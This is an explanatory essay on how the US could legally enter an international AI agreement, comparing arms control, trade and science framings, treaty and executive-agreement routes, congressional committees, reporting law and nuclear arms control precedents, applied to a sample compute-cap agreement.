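# Framing an AI agreement as arms control, trade or technology cooperation in US law and politics

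## What a frame can change: legal routes, committees and statutes

An international agreement on artificial intelligence (AI) is a commitment between governments about how they will develop, use, share or restrict AI systems. So far, governments have agreed mostly on declarations and cooperation in testing. Some researchers and politicians want binding limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train a model. The United States can enter an AI agreement by several legal routes, which differ in the votes they need and in how easily a later president can withdraw.

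Negotiators also have to decide what kind of agreement they are making. They could treat a limit on AI as arms control, like the nuclear treaties with Moscow. They could write it into a trade deal, or present it as cooperation in science and technology. An agreement's frame is the category under which officials negotiate, draft and defend it.

Most of the legal rules depend on what the parties promise each other, so renaming an agreement doesn't change how those rules apply. In practice, though, the frame often decides the legal route, because presidents have habits for each kind of agreement. They have sent most of the big nuclear arms agreements to the Senate as treaties, asked both houses to pass major trade agreements as ordinary legislation, and signed most science agreements without asking Congress for a vote.

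### A sample agreement

This section compares frames by applying each one to the same sample agreement of four clauses. The clauses come from a fifteen-article draft that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025 in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The institute is a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The draft puts the United States and China at the head of a coalition of states and gives each of the two countries a veto.

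Clause A caps training compute, the total number of calculations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Its thresholds come from the draft. Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 FLOP, or use more than 10^23 FLOP to train an existing model further. A developer needs no permission below 10^22 FLOP, but to use more than that it must first open its code and data to the coalition's technical staff and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

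These numbers are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from the end of 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the ceiling in mid-2025. They set it low deliberately because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold a year, so a fixed ceiling lets through a more capable model every year. For American law, this means clause A would forbid something that large American companies do as a business.

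Clause B of the draft lets inspectors enter data centers. Owners of any cluster of AI chips more powerful than sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must declare it and accept continuous on-site monitoring. The figure of sixteen follows from the thresholds in clause A. Sixteen H100s working at half their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days but take two years to reach 10^24. A hidden cluster of that size could therefore do small training runs but would be a poor way to break the ban. If the United States and China agree that a site looks suspicious, the host country must let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to twenty times a year.

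In the draft, Clause C sets a presumption of denial for any sale of AI chips or chipmaking machines to a country outside the agreement. Chip sales between parties get a presumption of approval, but machine sales do not, because a party could use the machines to build up its own chip supply and then leave the agreement.

Clause D consists of joint safety research and an incident hotline. Neither appears in the draft's articles. In the appendices, Scher and colleagues list hotlines between American and Chinese officials and funding for international AI safety research among the early steps that governments could take before they are ready for limits.

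The whole draft is framed as arms control. Its preamble follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, its surprise inspections follow the Chemical Weapons Convention, and a party may leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, which is the usual exit formula in weapons treaties. The same contents could be framed differently. Scher and colleagues expect that governments would in practice spread them over several agreements, and the four clauses place very different demands on American law. Clauses A and B bind private companies, so someone has to make the promises enforceable against them. Clause C can rely largely on existing export controls, which require a license to send listed goods, software or technology abroad, while Clause D needs some funding and a telephone line.

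### Four legal routes

In international law, any binding written agreement between states is a treaty. American lawyers use the word only for agreements that go through the Senate under Article II of the Constitution, and they call the other binding kinds executive agreements. Another type of document creates no legal obligation.

| Route | Approval it needs | Who can end it |
|---|---|---|
| Article II treaty | Two thirds of the senators present | In practice the president, under the treaty's exit clause |
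| Congressional-executive agreement | A majority in each house, before or after signature | Often the president, under the exit clause; only Congress can repeal the statute beneath it |
| Sole executive agreement | No vote | Any president |
| Non-binding instrument | No vote | Any president, at any time |

An Article II treaty can cover any subject genuinely of concern in foreign relations, so long as it does not violate the Constitution, according to *Negotiation and Conclusion* (2006), the chapter of the State Department's Foreign Affairs Manual that governs agreement-making. The difficulty is getting the Senate's consent. The Congressional Research Service's guide *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) describes the process. The president submits the text to the Senate, which refers it to the Committee on Foreign Relations. The committee may report it back, with or without a recommendation,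 or take no action. Unlike a bill, a treaty does not lapse when a Congress ends, and some remain with the committee for years. If the committee reports the treaty, senators can amend the text by simple majority and attach reservations or understandings to the resolution by which they consent. Only the final vote requires two thirds of the senators present, so 34 can defeat the treaty when all 100 are there. Even after a successful vote, the president still has to ratify the treaty and may decline to.

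Congress can authorize a congressional-executive agreement in advance, approve one that the president has already signed, or authorize talks while keeping the final say, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements (Part II)* (2023). Advance authority may be broad or narrow. The Foreign Assistance Act lets the president give military aid on any terms the president thinks will promote peace, while the CLOUD Act permits data-sharing agreements only with countries that protect privacy and civil liberties well. A bill approving an agreement is subject to ordinary Senate rules, so opponents can usually force supporters to find sixty votes to end debate. Trade promotion authority, a temporary statute, removes that obstacle by guaranteeing qualifying trade agreements a simple-majority vote without amendment.

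Some statutes use a weaker check that the Congressional Research Service calls "report-and-wait". The president sends the agreement to Congress, and after a set period it takes effect unless Congress passes a joint resolution of disapproval, which needs both houses and which the president can veto. If all senators vote, a president needs 67 of them to approve a treaty but only 34 to sustain a veto of a disapproval resolution, because an override takes two thirds of both houses. Two agreements with the same obligations can therefore have quite different chances of taking effect, depending on which statute covers them.

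A sole executive agreement rests on the president's own constitutional powers. The State Department lists four: to represent the nation in foreign affairs, to receive ambassadors and recognize governments, to command the armed forces, and to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Such an agreement must not conflict with an act of Congress. Karen Sokol's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) notes that the Supreme Court has upheld some sole executive agreements that settled claims against foreign governments but has never defined the power very precisely. Presidents have used it liberally, recently for a security agreement with Ukraine, a status of forces agreement with Ecuador, and economic agreements with several countries in the Indo-Pacific. Clause D would fit easily among these agreements, but Clause A would not, because a president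 who signed it alone would still need a statute, existing or new, to enforce the cap against an American company.

The State Department also recognizes executive agreements that rest on an earlier treaty. In a case about American troops in Japan, cited by the Congressional Research Service, the Supreme Court accepted an agreement on criminal jurisdiction without a further Senate vote. The Senate had already consented to a security treaty that provided for such agreements. Senators knew about the later agreement when they consented, and it is unclear how the Court would have ruled if they had not. An AI treaty would raise this question sooner than most. The draft by Scher and colleagues lets the coalition's technical staff change the compute thresholds within days, subject to an American or Chinese veto, so the Senate could consent to a threshold of 10^24 FLOP without knowing what would replace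 it.

Non-binding instruments, which include joint statements, memoranda of understanding and many summit declarations, carry only political weight. The president can make one without a congressional vote or a statute, and the State Department cited only Article II in every legal justification it published for them through October 2025.

The last column of the table depends more on practice than on the text of the Constitution, which covers making treaties but not ending them. In 1979 members of Congress sued to stop President Carter from ending the defense treaty with Taiwan, and the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed without a majority for any view of the merits. Presidents have continued to leave treaties on their own, as with the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles in 2019. Congress has pushed back in at least one case. A 2023 law bars the president from leaving NATO without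 the approval of two thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but whether such a law can constitutionally bind an unwilling president is unsettled. Within the executive branch, the State Department requires a memorandum and authorization from the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary has designated, before anyone ends an agreement or even begins to explore doing so with a foreign government.

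So the Senate's consent alone does not bind a later president much more firmly than an executive agreement would, but domestic legislation can. If Congress had passed a statute that fined companies for training runs above 10^24 FLOP, the fines would still apply after the president left the agreement, unless Congress had tied them to it or later repealed them. A treaty often needs such a statute as well. After the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention, Congress passed a 1998 act applying it to private industry. Congress also amended the Clean Air Act to carry out the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting substances.

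### How the State Department picks a route

Lawyers and officials at the State Department choose among the routes using the Circular 175 procedure, named after a departmental circular of December 1955. Before talks begin, the office that wants an agreement sends an action memorandum and a legal analysis to the Secretary of State or a delegate. The office must clear the memorandum with the Legal Adviser, the bureau that deals with Congress, and any other agency that has a substantial interest. If the office requests only permission to negotiate, it must make a separate request for permission to sign.

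Constitutional limits come first. If more than one route is lawful, the State Department tells its officials to consider eight factors:

1. how far the agreement brings commitments or risks for the nation as a whole;
2. whether its makers intend it to affect state laws;
3. whether it can take effect without new legislation from Congress;
4. past American practice with similar agreements;
5. which type of agreement Congress prefers;
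6. how formal the agreement ought to be;
7. how long it will last, how quickly the parties need it, and whether it is routine or short-term;
8. general international practice with similar agreements.

The manual assigns no weights to its factors, so a lawyer can defend more than one answer in a hard case. But the factors favor different routes for different parts of the sample agreement. A cap on training compute commits the whole country, would probably conflict with state AI laws, and needs legislation to bind companies, which all favor approval by the Senate or by both houses. A hotline is cheap and quick to arrange and needs no change in the law, which favors the president's signature alone. Clause C falls in between. The executive branch already licenses chip exports under statute, so a promise to refuse certain licenses may require nothing new from Congress.

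The memorandum must also disclose whether the agreement would commit funds beyond the approved budget or would probably require a major new regulation. If either is true, it must describe the arrangements made with the Office of Management and Budget. Clause A would almost certainly trigger the disclosure about regulation.

When the right legal route is in doubt, officials refer the question to the Assistant Legal Adviser for Treaty Affairs, or to the Secretary of State if the dispute is serious. They are also supposed to consult congressional leaders and committees as appropriate, but consultation doesn't give Congress a veto. To overrule the choice, Congress has to legislate. The Congressional Research Service notes that Congress has at times done so by forbidding the president to join a particular agreement unless the Senate consents to it as a treaty or a statute authorizes it.

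### Which committees get the agreement

A bill or treaty usually reaches the floor through a committee, whose members decide whether to hold hearings, what to change, and whether to let it die. Committees differ in their expertise and in which lobbyists know them best, so a frame that moved an agreement from one committee to another could change its prospects.

Framing does not change which committee handles an Article II treaty. Under the *Rules of the Committee on Foreign Relations* (2023), the Senate Foreign Relations Committee is the only Senate committee that handles treaties, whether they concern chip exports or joint research. The House has no part in approving them. Under the same rules, the committee cannot report anything unless a majority of its members is physically present, including at least one from each party, so a minority party could hold up an AI treaty by keeping all its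 members away.

Legislation is different. It goes to whichever committee has the subject, and the two chambers divide the subjects in different ways.

| Subject | Senate committee | House committee |
|---|---|---|
| Treaties | Foreign Relations | None |
| Executive agreements in general | Foreign Relations | Foreign Affairs |
| Reciprocal trade agreements | Finance | Ways and Means |
| Export controls | Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs | Foreign Affairs |
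| Science and technology policy | Commerce, Science, and Transportation | Science, Space, and Technology |
| Defense | Armed Services | Armed Services |

Unusually, the *Standing Rules of the Senate* assign export controls to the Banking Committee, along with monetary policy and public housing, while in the House they belong to the Foreign Affairs Committee. A bill to carry out clause C would therefore go to senators who mostly work on finance and representatives who mostly work on diplomacy.

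Of the three frames, only trade takes an executive agreement away from the Senate Foreign Relations Committee. The committee's jurisdiction covers "Treaties and executive agreements, except reciprocal trade agreements", which go to the Finance Committee. There is no similar exception for science. The Foreign Relations Committee lists international scientific affairs among its subjects, as far as they relate to foreign policy, along with the international side of nuclear energy. A science label might bring in the Commerce Committee, but Foreign Relations would keep its jurisdiction.

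Sponsors can influence which committee receives a bill by changing its text, but not by choosing its title. When senators disagree about where a bill belongs, Senate Rule XVII requires the presiding officer to send it, without debate, to the committee whose subject matter "predominates" in the text. The full Senate can reverse that decision on appeal. A bill that approved all four clauses at once would look mainly like a foreign relations bill. If most of its pages amended the export control statute, Banking would have a good claim, and a bill that mainly limited how large a model American companies may train would interest Commerce. Sponsors could also split the agreement into separate bills. In the House, the Speaker may refer one bill to several committees and names one of them as primary, so disputes there are often about which committee that will be.

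Members of Congress can avoid much of this by using the annual defense bill. It starts in the Armed Services committees and passes nearly every year, and members of other committees attach measures to it that would struggle to pass alone. The latest overhaul of the law on reporting international agreements to Congress passed this way, as section 5947 of the defense act for fiscal year 2023.

### What the president must tell Congress

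Congress passed the Case-Zablocki Act in 1972 because presidents were making executive agreements that some members never heard about. The act originally required the Secretary of State to send Congress the text of an agreement within 60 days after it entered into force. A 2022 overhaul replaced this with a monthly report to the leaders of both parties in each chamber and to the Senate Foreign Relations and House Foreign Affairs committees. The report must include every executive agreement that officials signed or finalized in the previous month, even if it is not yet in force, along with the legal authority for it. An agency that concludes an agreement has 15 days to send the text to the State Department, which must publish most agreements within 120 days after they take effect.

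The bigger change is that since September 2023 the State Department has also had to report certain non-binding documents, which the statute calls qualifying non-binding instruments. An instrument involving a foreign government, an international organization or another foreign entity qualifies if it is likely to have a significant impact on American foreign policy, or if the chair or ranking member (the senior member from the minority party) of the Senate Foreign Relations or House Foreign Affairs committee asks about it in writing. One member of the minority party can therefore get the text of a pledge that the president never meant to submit to anyone. The Congressional Research Service gives an example from April 2025, when the ranking member of Senate Foreign Relations asked for the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining people whom the United States had removed. The diplomatic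 notes appeared in the department's report for May.

Officials judge significance by weighing considerations listed in the department's regulation (Federal Register, 2023), none of which is decisive alone. They include whether the document starts a major new policy with another country, affects the rights of people in the United States, touches state laws or the budget, would require a change in American law, creates a new commitment or risk for the entire nation, or interests Congress or the public. Most of these would apply to a non-binding promise by the United States and China to keep training runs below 10^24 FLOP.

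The reporting rules have gaps, some of which matter for AI. The statute exempts non-binding instruments that rest on the authorities of the Defense Department, the armed forces or the intelligence agencies, and a letter from a committee does not override the exemption. Some legal scholars suspect that a considerable number of documents go unreported as a result. Under the regulation, statements recording the general outcome of a meeting between senior officials will also usually go unreported if the government publishes them within thirty days. The text is then public, but Congress does not get the explanation of legal authority that comes with a report. The Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements but has no such requirement for non-binding ones. If two leaders agreed over dinner to pause AI training, it is unclear whether anyone would have to write that down.

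The Act gives Congress little more than information. According to the Federal Register text, a failure to follow the department's regulation does not invalidate an agreement or give anyone a right to sue. Members who learn of a commitment they dislike must use hearings, spending bills or new legislation to challenge it.

### Obligations, negotiators and labels

"Framing" can mean the obligations in an agreement, the officials who negotiate it, or the label the president gives it in public. An administration can choose each of these independently. For example, it could have its trade negotiators write a cap on training compute and then announce the result as a breakthrough in science.

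Most of the legal tests depend only on the obligations. The clearest example is the test for whether a document is binding. Under the regulation in the Federal Register, State Department lawyers ask whether the parties are governments or intergovernmental organizations that intend to be bound under international law, whether the undertaking is significant, and whether its terms are specific enough to judge performance. An agreement can be binding whatever its title, even if it is called a memorandum, an exchange of letters or agreed minutes. Intent matters most, and lawyers look for it in the wording and the context. The regulation cites the Helsinki Final Act of 1975 as a document that its signers meant to have only political force, and a promise to "help develop a more viable world economic system" as language too vague to bind. A numerical ceiling with on-site inspectors is far more specific.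 Negotiators who wanted clause A to be non-binding would have to state explicitly that it creates no legal obligation.

Several statutes also apply because of what an agreement does, whatever the president calls it. The Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts agreements that limit American armaments, and section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act requires review of agreements to share civil nuclear technology. An act of Congress overrides a conflicting sole executive agreement, however the agreement is framed. Whether clause A needs legislation depends on what it requires of companies.

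The choice of negotiators has narrower legal effects. It can determine whether a non-binding agreement must be reported to Congress. If the Commerce Department set up the hotline in clause D by an informal memorandum, the memorandum would be reportable if it were significant or a committee leader asked for it. If the Pentagon set up the same hotline under its own authorities, the exemption would apply and the memorandum would not have to be reported. For a binding agreement, any agency must consult the Secretary of State before signing. The choice of negotiators also affects which committees are consulted. Trade officials are used to consulting Finance and Ways and Means, and a trade agreement can get an expedited vote only if they have followed the objectives and procedures Congress set.

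The public label has the least legal force of the three. It cannot make an agreement binding or exempt it from a statute. It can help in the Circular 175 procedure, where lawyers must consider the type of agreement Congress prefers and past practice with "similar" agreements, because similarity depends partly on presentation. A lawyer who accepts that a compute cap resembles a limit on missiles will find a long practice of going to Congress, while one who sees it as a technical arrangement between research agencies will find hundreds of agreements that presidents signed on their own. The comparison with research agreements works for clause D but is a stretch for clause A, because science agreements seldom forbid private companies to do anything.

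## Arms control: SALT I, the test ban and New START

Presidents can sign many kinds of agreement on their own authority, but the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961 restricts them when the subject is weapons. It forbids the government to promise significant limits on American arms without the consent of the Senate or the approval of both houses of Congress. Congress passed the Act to create an agency that would prepare for disarmament talks, and the State Department took over the agency's work in 1999.

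### The rule in the 1961 Act

The rule is now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. The government may not use the Act "or any other Act" to commit the country to cutting or capping its forces or armaments "in a militarily significant manner", unless the president uses the treaty power or Congress authorizes the step by "further affirmative legislation". The word "further" suggests that a president can't rely on a general statute already in force. Before Congress added "militarily significant" in 1994, the rule covered any obligation to limit arms, however small.

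The rule is aimed at agreements that rest on the president's signature alone. It permits either an Article II treaty or a congressional-executive agreement, so a president who expects 60 Senate votes but not 67 can lawfully choose ordinary legislation.

The definition of arms control in section 2552, part of the U.S. Code's *Arms Control and Disarmament* chapter, is broader than the voting rule in section 2573(b). It covers identifying, verifying and inspecting "armed forces and armaments of all kinds" under an international agreement, as well as limiting or eliminating them. An agreement that only let each side inspect the other's weapons would be arms control, but section 2573(b) would not require a vote on it because the agreement would not reduce or limit anything.

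The wording gives a president two ways to argue that even a limit needs no vote. The president could make the pledge non-binding, so that it doesn't "obligate" the country, or argue that the rule covers only actions taken under an act of Congress, while a sole executive agreement rests on the Constitution. The constitutional argument is riskier because the government's own lawyers have described the rule without that qualification. Justice Department lawyers wrote in *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) that the Act applies to any action obliging the country to limit its arms in a militarily significant way.

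### SALT I: one summit, two routes

President Nixon signed two agreements with the Soviet Union in Moscow in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited each country to two sites for shooting down incoming missiles and had no end date. The Interim Agreement, often called SALT I, restricted the building of new land-based and submarine-launched missiles for five years.

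Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate, which consented 88 to 2. The Interim Agreement went to both houses as a joint resolution, which counted as the "further affirmative legislation" that the 1961 Act requires. The resolution passed 88 to 2 in the Senate and 329 to 7 in the House. Nixon signed it on September 30, and the agreement took effect three days later.

Both agreements limited important weapons, so their content did not require different routes. Their different lengths may help explain the split. A five-year freeze looks more like a stopgap than a permanent ban does, and duration is one of the factors that State Department lawyers weigh when they choose a route. The Justice Department lists two other political-military arrangements that Congress approved by legislation between 1970 and 1990, both about American monitors and peacekeepers in the Sinai. It notes that presidents could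 arguably have submitted the freeze and both Sinai arrangements as treaties. In 1988 a State Department lawyer advised that neither the Act nor the Constitution requires a president to use a particular route for an arms control agreement. The lawyer also observed that, with one exception, every significant arms control agreement of recent decades had gone to the Senate as a treaty.

The main critic of the Interim Agreement was Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington state who was hawkish on defense. The agreement left the Soviet Union with more missiles, although the United States was ahead in missiles that carried several warheads. According to *The Ratification Premium* (Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, 2018), the White House responded to Jackson by backing an amendment that called for equality in any later agreement, and Jackson accepted the promise that Nixon would correct the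 imbalance next time. In a single resolution, Congress approved the agreement and gave the president an instruction for the next negotiation.

Presidents have also reached understandings with Moscow without asking Congress. The Justice Department's opinion cites a law review article that lists several, including the 1963 agreement to set up a hotline and unwritten understandings about pausing nuclear tests and keeping nuclear weapons out of orbit. The hotline is a close precedent for clause D of the sample agreement. The unwritten test moratorium, which lasted from 1958 to 1961, resembles what two governments might do if they wanted to pause large AI training runs before agreeing on a text.

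### The Senate's attempts to insist on treaties

Some senators thought that presidents were using other routes to avoid the two-thirds vote. *Treaty Powers Resolution* (1977), a record of hearings in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, covers an attempt to stop them. The resolution, which Senator Dick Clark of Iowa introduced in 1976, would have let the Senate declare by simple resolution that an agreement was really a treaty. Until the president submitted the agreement for the Senate's consent, any senator could then have blocked a bill to fund it by raising a point of order. Clark pointed out that presidents had recently asked for the Senate's consent to agreements on shrimp fishing off Brazil and on three uninhabited coral reefs, but not to SALT I. He objected to the procedure, even though both houses had voted on SALT I and the Senate's margin far exceeded two thirds.

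In the 1980s senators worried more about presidents reinterpreting old treaties than about presidents avoiding new ones. In 1986 the Reagan administration adopted a "broad" reading of the ABM Treaty that would have allowed tests of missile defenses in space. Senator Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat and defense specialist, argued that this amounted to amending the treaty. When the Senate consented to the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 1988, it added the Biden condition, which holds the president to the meaning the two branches shared when the Senate voted. The president can adopt a different meaning only with the Senate's consent or a statute. In 1991 the Senate declared that the same principles apply to all treaties.

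President Clinton then tried to change the ABM Treaty without going back to the Senate. After the Soviet Union broke up, his administration negotiated an agreement that made Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan the Soviet Union's successors under the treaty. Another agreement distinguished long-range missile defenses, which the treaty limited, from short-range ones, which it did not. Congress had already provided, in a section of the defense act for fiscal year 1995, that no agreement substantively modifying the ABM Treaty would bind the United States unless the president made it under the treaty power.

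In November 1996 the White House told Congress that it did not need the Senate's consent. It argued that the executive branch had long decided who succeeds to a dissolved country's treaties, and that the new arrangement preserved the treaty's purpose. Baker Spring of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, replied in *The Senate Should Block the White House's End Run* (1997) that the change was substantive. He argued that a treaty between two equal parties would become a treaty among five, that only one of the four successors could have a missile defense site, and that the United States could be outnumbered in a commission that worked by consensus.

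The White House attached the Justice Department's opinion to its report. The department's lawyers concluded that Congress can authorize the president to change an arms control treaty substantially by executive agreement. They reasoned that Congress can override a treaty's effect in domestic law by passing a later statute, and that under international law the parties to a treaty can change their obligations whenever they all agree. They argued that the president can agree for the United States with Congress's authorization, because the president's foreign affairs powers are greatest when Congress has added its own. They cited SALT I, the 1961 Act and the Biden condition as evidence that both branches already accepted legislation as an alternative to a treaty. They also acknowledged the dissent of the constitutional scholar Laurence Tribe, who argued that the treaty clause was the only route.

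Spring didn't contest the general principle but argued that Congress had given no such authorization. In Spring's view, the 1995 defense act required a treaty, and the White House was relying on a strained reading of a different law about funding. No court settled the matter, and it lost its importance when the United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002.

The episode is relevant to clause A because the draft by Scher and colleagues lets technical staff change the compute thresholds after the agreement takes effect. Under the Justice Department's reasoning, Congress could authorize such changes in advance, for example by letting the president accept any threshold between 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP. But if Congress distrusted the president, it could require a new treaty for every substantive change, as it did in 1994. The department's lawyers also reasoned in a footnote that if a president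 can end a treaty alone, a president can probably also release the country from particular duties under it, but that this doesn't necessarily mean a president can add new ones. By that logic, a president could more easily accept a higher compute ceiling than a lower one.

### The 1999 and 2010 votes

Senators of both parties supported most of the major nuclear agreements with Moscow by large margins. Kreps and colleagues compiled the figures in the table.

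| Agreement | President who signed it | Senate vote | Voting Republicans in favor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty | Kennedy | 80–19 | 76% |
| ABM Treaty | Nixon | 88–2 | 98% |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | Nixon | 88–2 | 100% |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Reagan | 93–5 | 91% |
| START I | George H. W. Bush | 93–6 | 88% |
| Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty | Clinton | 48–51 | 7% |
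| New START | Obama | 71–26 | 32% |

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty would have banned all nuclear test explosions. Clinton signed it in 1996, and the Senate rejected it in 1999. Every Democrat who voted on it was in favor, and nearly every Republican was against. The treaty needed 66 votes, two thirds of the 99 senators who voted, and fell 18 short. It also lacked a simple majority, so Clinton could not have won approval by submitting it as ordinary legislation.

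New START, which Obama signed with Russia in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. It needed 65 of the 97 Senate votes cast and got 71, also more than the 60 needed to end debate on an ordinary bill. So the choice of a treaty did not decide the outcome in either case. The treaty route hurts a president whose agreement has the support of 60 to 66 senators, and an AI agreement could easily have that level of support.

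To win Senate support for New START, Obama offered $80 billion to modernize the nuclear arsenal when he submitted the treaty in May 2010. He added $4.1 billion in November, after Republicans gained seats in the midterm elections, bringing the total to about $85 billion over ten years. He also assured the Senate in a letter that the treaty would not restrict missile defense and that work on a system in Europe was going ahead.

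The administration aimed these concessions mainly at Jon Kyl of Arizona, the second-ranking Republican in the Senate, whose colleagues had more or less deputized him to negotiate for them. Administration officials had at least thirty exchanges with Kyl, but he withdrew his support in November. They kept the offer open and won over another conservative, Bob Corker of Tennessee. They also secured the support of the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and of secretaries of state who had served the previous five Republican presidents.

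### Why some presidents pay more for a treaty

George W. Bush had a much easier time with a similar treaty. The Strategic Offensive Reductions Treaty of 2002 committed the United States and Russia to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed warheads each, and the Senate approved it with no votes against. Some Democrats complained that its verification was weak, but they preferred it to no treaty.

Kreps and colleagues explain the difference with a mathematical model of bargaining between a president and the Senate. Each politician in the model cares about two things: the resources left over for civilian life, and the share of some international prize that military strength can win. If the United States spends a share m_D of its resources on its military and its rival spends m_F, a politician's payoff is

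U = (1 − m_D) + g × m_D / (m_D + m_F)

The number g measures how hawkish the politician is. Suppose, for example, that the United States spends 15 percent of its resources on the military and its rival 10 percent, and a treaty would lower these to 12 and 5 percent. If the rival cheats, it stays at 10 while the United States drops to 12.

| | No treaty | Both sides comply | Rival cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
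| Hawk (g = 0.9) | 1.39 | 1.52 | 1.37 |
| Dove (g = 0.4) | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.10 |

In the model, the hawk gains from the treaty only if the rival complies, while the dove gains slightly even if the rival cheats, because the dove already thought military spending was too high. Most senators can't judge for themselves whether the rival will comply, but they can infer that the treaty is probably safe if a hawkish president signs it. They can't infer this from a dovish president's signature, because that president might have signed even if the rival was likely to cheat.

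A dovish president therefore needs the support of a well-informed senator who is known to be tough on defense. That senator can ask for an extra concession in return, which Kreps and colleagues call a "ratification premium". Other senators can still trust the endorsement, because they can see how much the president conceded, and the endorser would have demanded much more to back an unsafe treaty. The concession usually has to be military, because a senator who endorsed a nuclear treaty in return for a new highway would not be very convincing.

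Nixon promised the Joint Chiefs new submarines and bombers when seeking approval of the 1972 SALT I agreements, but his administration had wanted these anyway. Jimmy Carter had more trouble with SALT II in 1979. Senator Sam Nunn and two colleagues asked for the defense budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation, while Carter had proposed 3 percent. Carter conceded about 4 percent in December. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Carter gave up on ratification. Dan Caldwell, who wrote a book on the ratification debate, believes the Senate would have approved the treaty if it had voted in August.

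Four cases can't prove a general rule, and other things changed between the treaties in each pair. Russia had invaded Georgia in 2008, and New START had a new inspection system that senators could criticize. Party politics may also matter more than views on defense. *Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control*, an article summarized by the Foreign Policy Research Institute, attributes most of the opposition to New START to polarization and the election calendar. It notes that Obama held the vote after the midterms to reduce the political risk for moderate Republicans. Kreps and colleagues accept that the two explanations are hard to separate, because in their model a senator who gains from denying the president a victory behaves the same way as a more hawkish senator. Under either explanation, polarization increases what a president must concede to get a treaty ratified, and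 they expect it to push Democratic presidents toward executive agreements that avoid the Senate.

If the model carries over to AI, a president with a reputation for toughness on China could get a compute cap through the Senate with fewer concessions than one who had campaigned against dangerous AI. Those concessions might include more money for military AI or cyber defense, as long as the agreement didn't restrict them. But according to the researchers, few interest groups lobby on nuclear treaties, whereas on trade, companies with money at stake inform and pressure Congress, so a president has more people to satisfy and less of an information advantage. A cap on training compute would be like trade in this respect, even if the president called it arms control, so it could be harder to pass than a nuclear treaty.

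### After New START expired

New START could be extended only once, for up to five years, and the United States and Russia used that extension in 2021. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation. The treaty expired in February 2026, leaving no binding limit on the two largest nuclear arsenals. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal under which both sides would avoid drastic steps for six months while they discussed a replacement.

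Days before New START expired, President Trump dismissed the loss, saying "We'll just do a better agreement," according to Averre (2026) in *Trump's Nuclear Deal has a Three-Body Problem*. He wanted the new agreement to include China. Six months after the expiry, the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that Moscow had offered to keep the limits in place but Washington had declined. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks should have started "yesterday", as DeCamp (2026) reported in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*.

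Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, and issued a "peace declaration". They affirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Putin said the declaration would not force countries to comply. China has little reason to accept numerical limits because its arsenal is much smaller. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026).

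Neither a handshake nor a declaration of this kind obliges the United States to limit its weapons, so the 1961 Act gave Congress no vote on them. Congress would get a vote on new warhead limits if they were binding. A compute cap might partly avoid another problem in the nuclear talks. Equal warhead limits would let China build up while the United States and Russia cut, and unequal limits would conflict with the principle of equality that Jackson put into law in 1972. Clause A sets the same ceiling for everyone, although the country with the most advanced AI industry would give up more.

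### Does a compute cap limit "armaments"?

Whether section 2573(b) applies to clause A depends mostly on the word "armaments", which the Act does not define. In ordinary speech, a model that a company trains to write software or answer customers' questions is not an armament. The rule also concerns the armaments "of the United States", which most naturally means the government's own. Section 2576 of the Act also requires agencies to tell the State Department about certain expensive programs for "armaments, ammunition, implements of war, or military facilities", and separately about programs involving "technology with potential military application". If "armaments" already included such technology, Congress would not have needed the separate category.

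There is a reasonable case that the agreement is arms control. The definition of arms control refers to armaments "of all kinds", and the test is whether a limit is militarily significant, which makes its effect on the armed forces relevant. If the Pentagon buys its most capable AI from private companies, a ceiling on what those companies may train also limits what the Pentagon can buy. Section 2576 can also support this view, because Congress thought civilian-looking technology could affect arms control talks and wanted negotiators to know about it. A senator could add that the draft copies its preamble, inspections and exit clause from weapons treaties.

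On the text alone, the narrower reading seems better for a cap that applies only to civilian companies. Environmental rules and taxes also affect what the Pentagon can buy, and nobody calls agreements about them arms control. Calling the cap arms control would not change this, though it might make senators angrier about being left out.

The answer is different for military systems. As drafted, Clause A bars everyone from exceeding the ceiling, which would include the armed forces and their contractors. If the Pentagon could not train a large model to choose targets or steer drones, the United States would have accepted a limit on something much closer to an armament. A ceiling that stopped the military from building systems it would otherwise have built would be hard to call insignificant. The president would then need a treaty or new legislation before making a binding promise.

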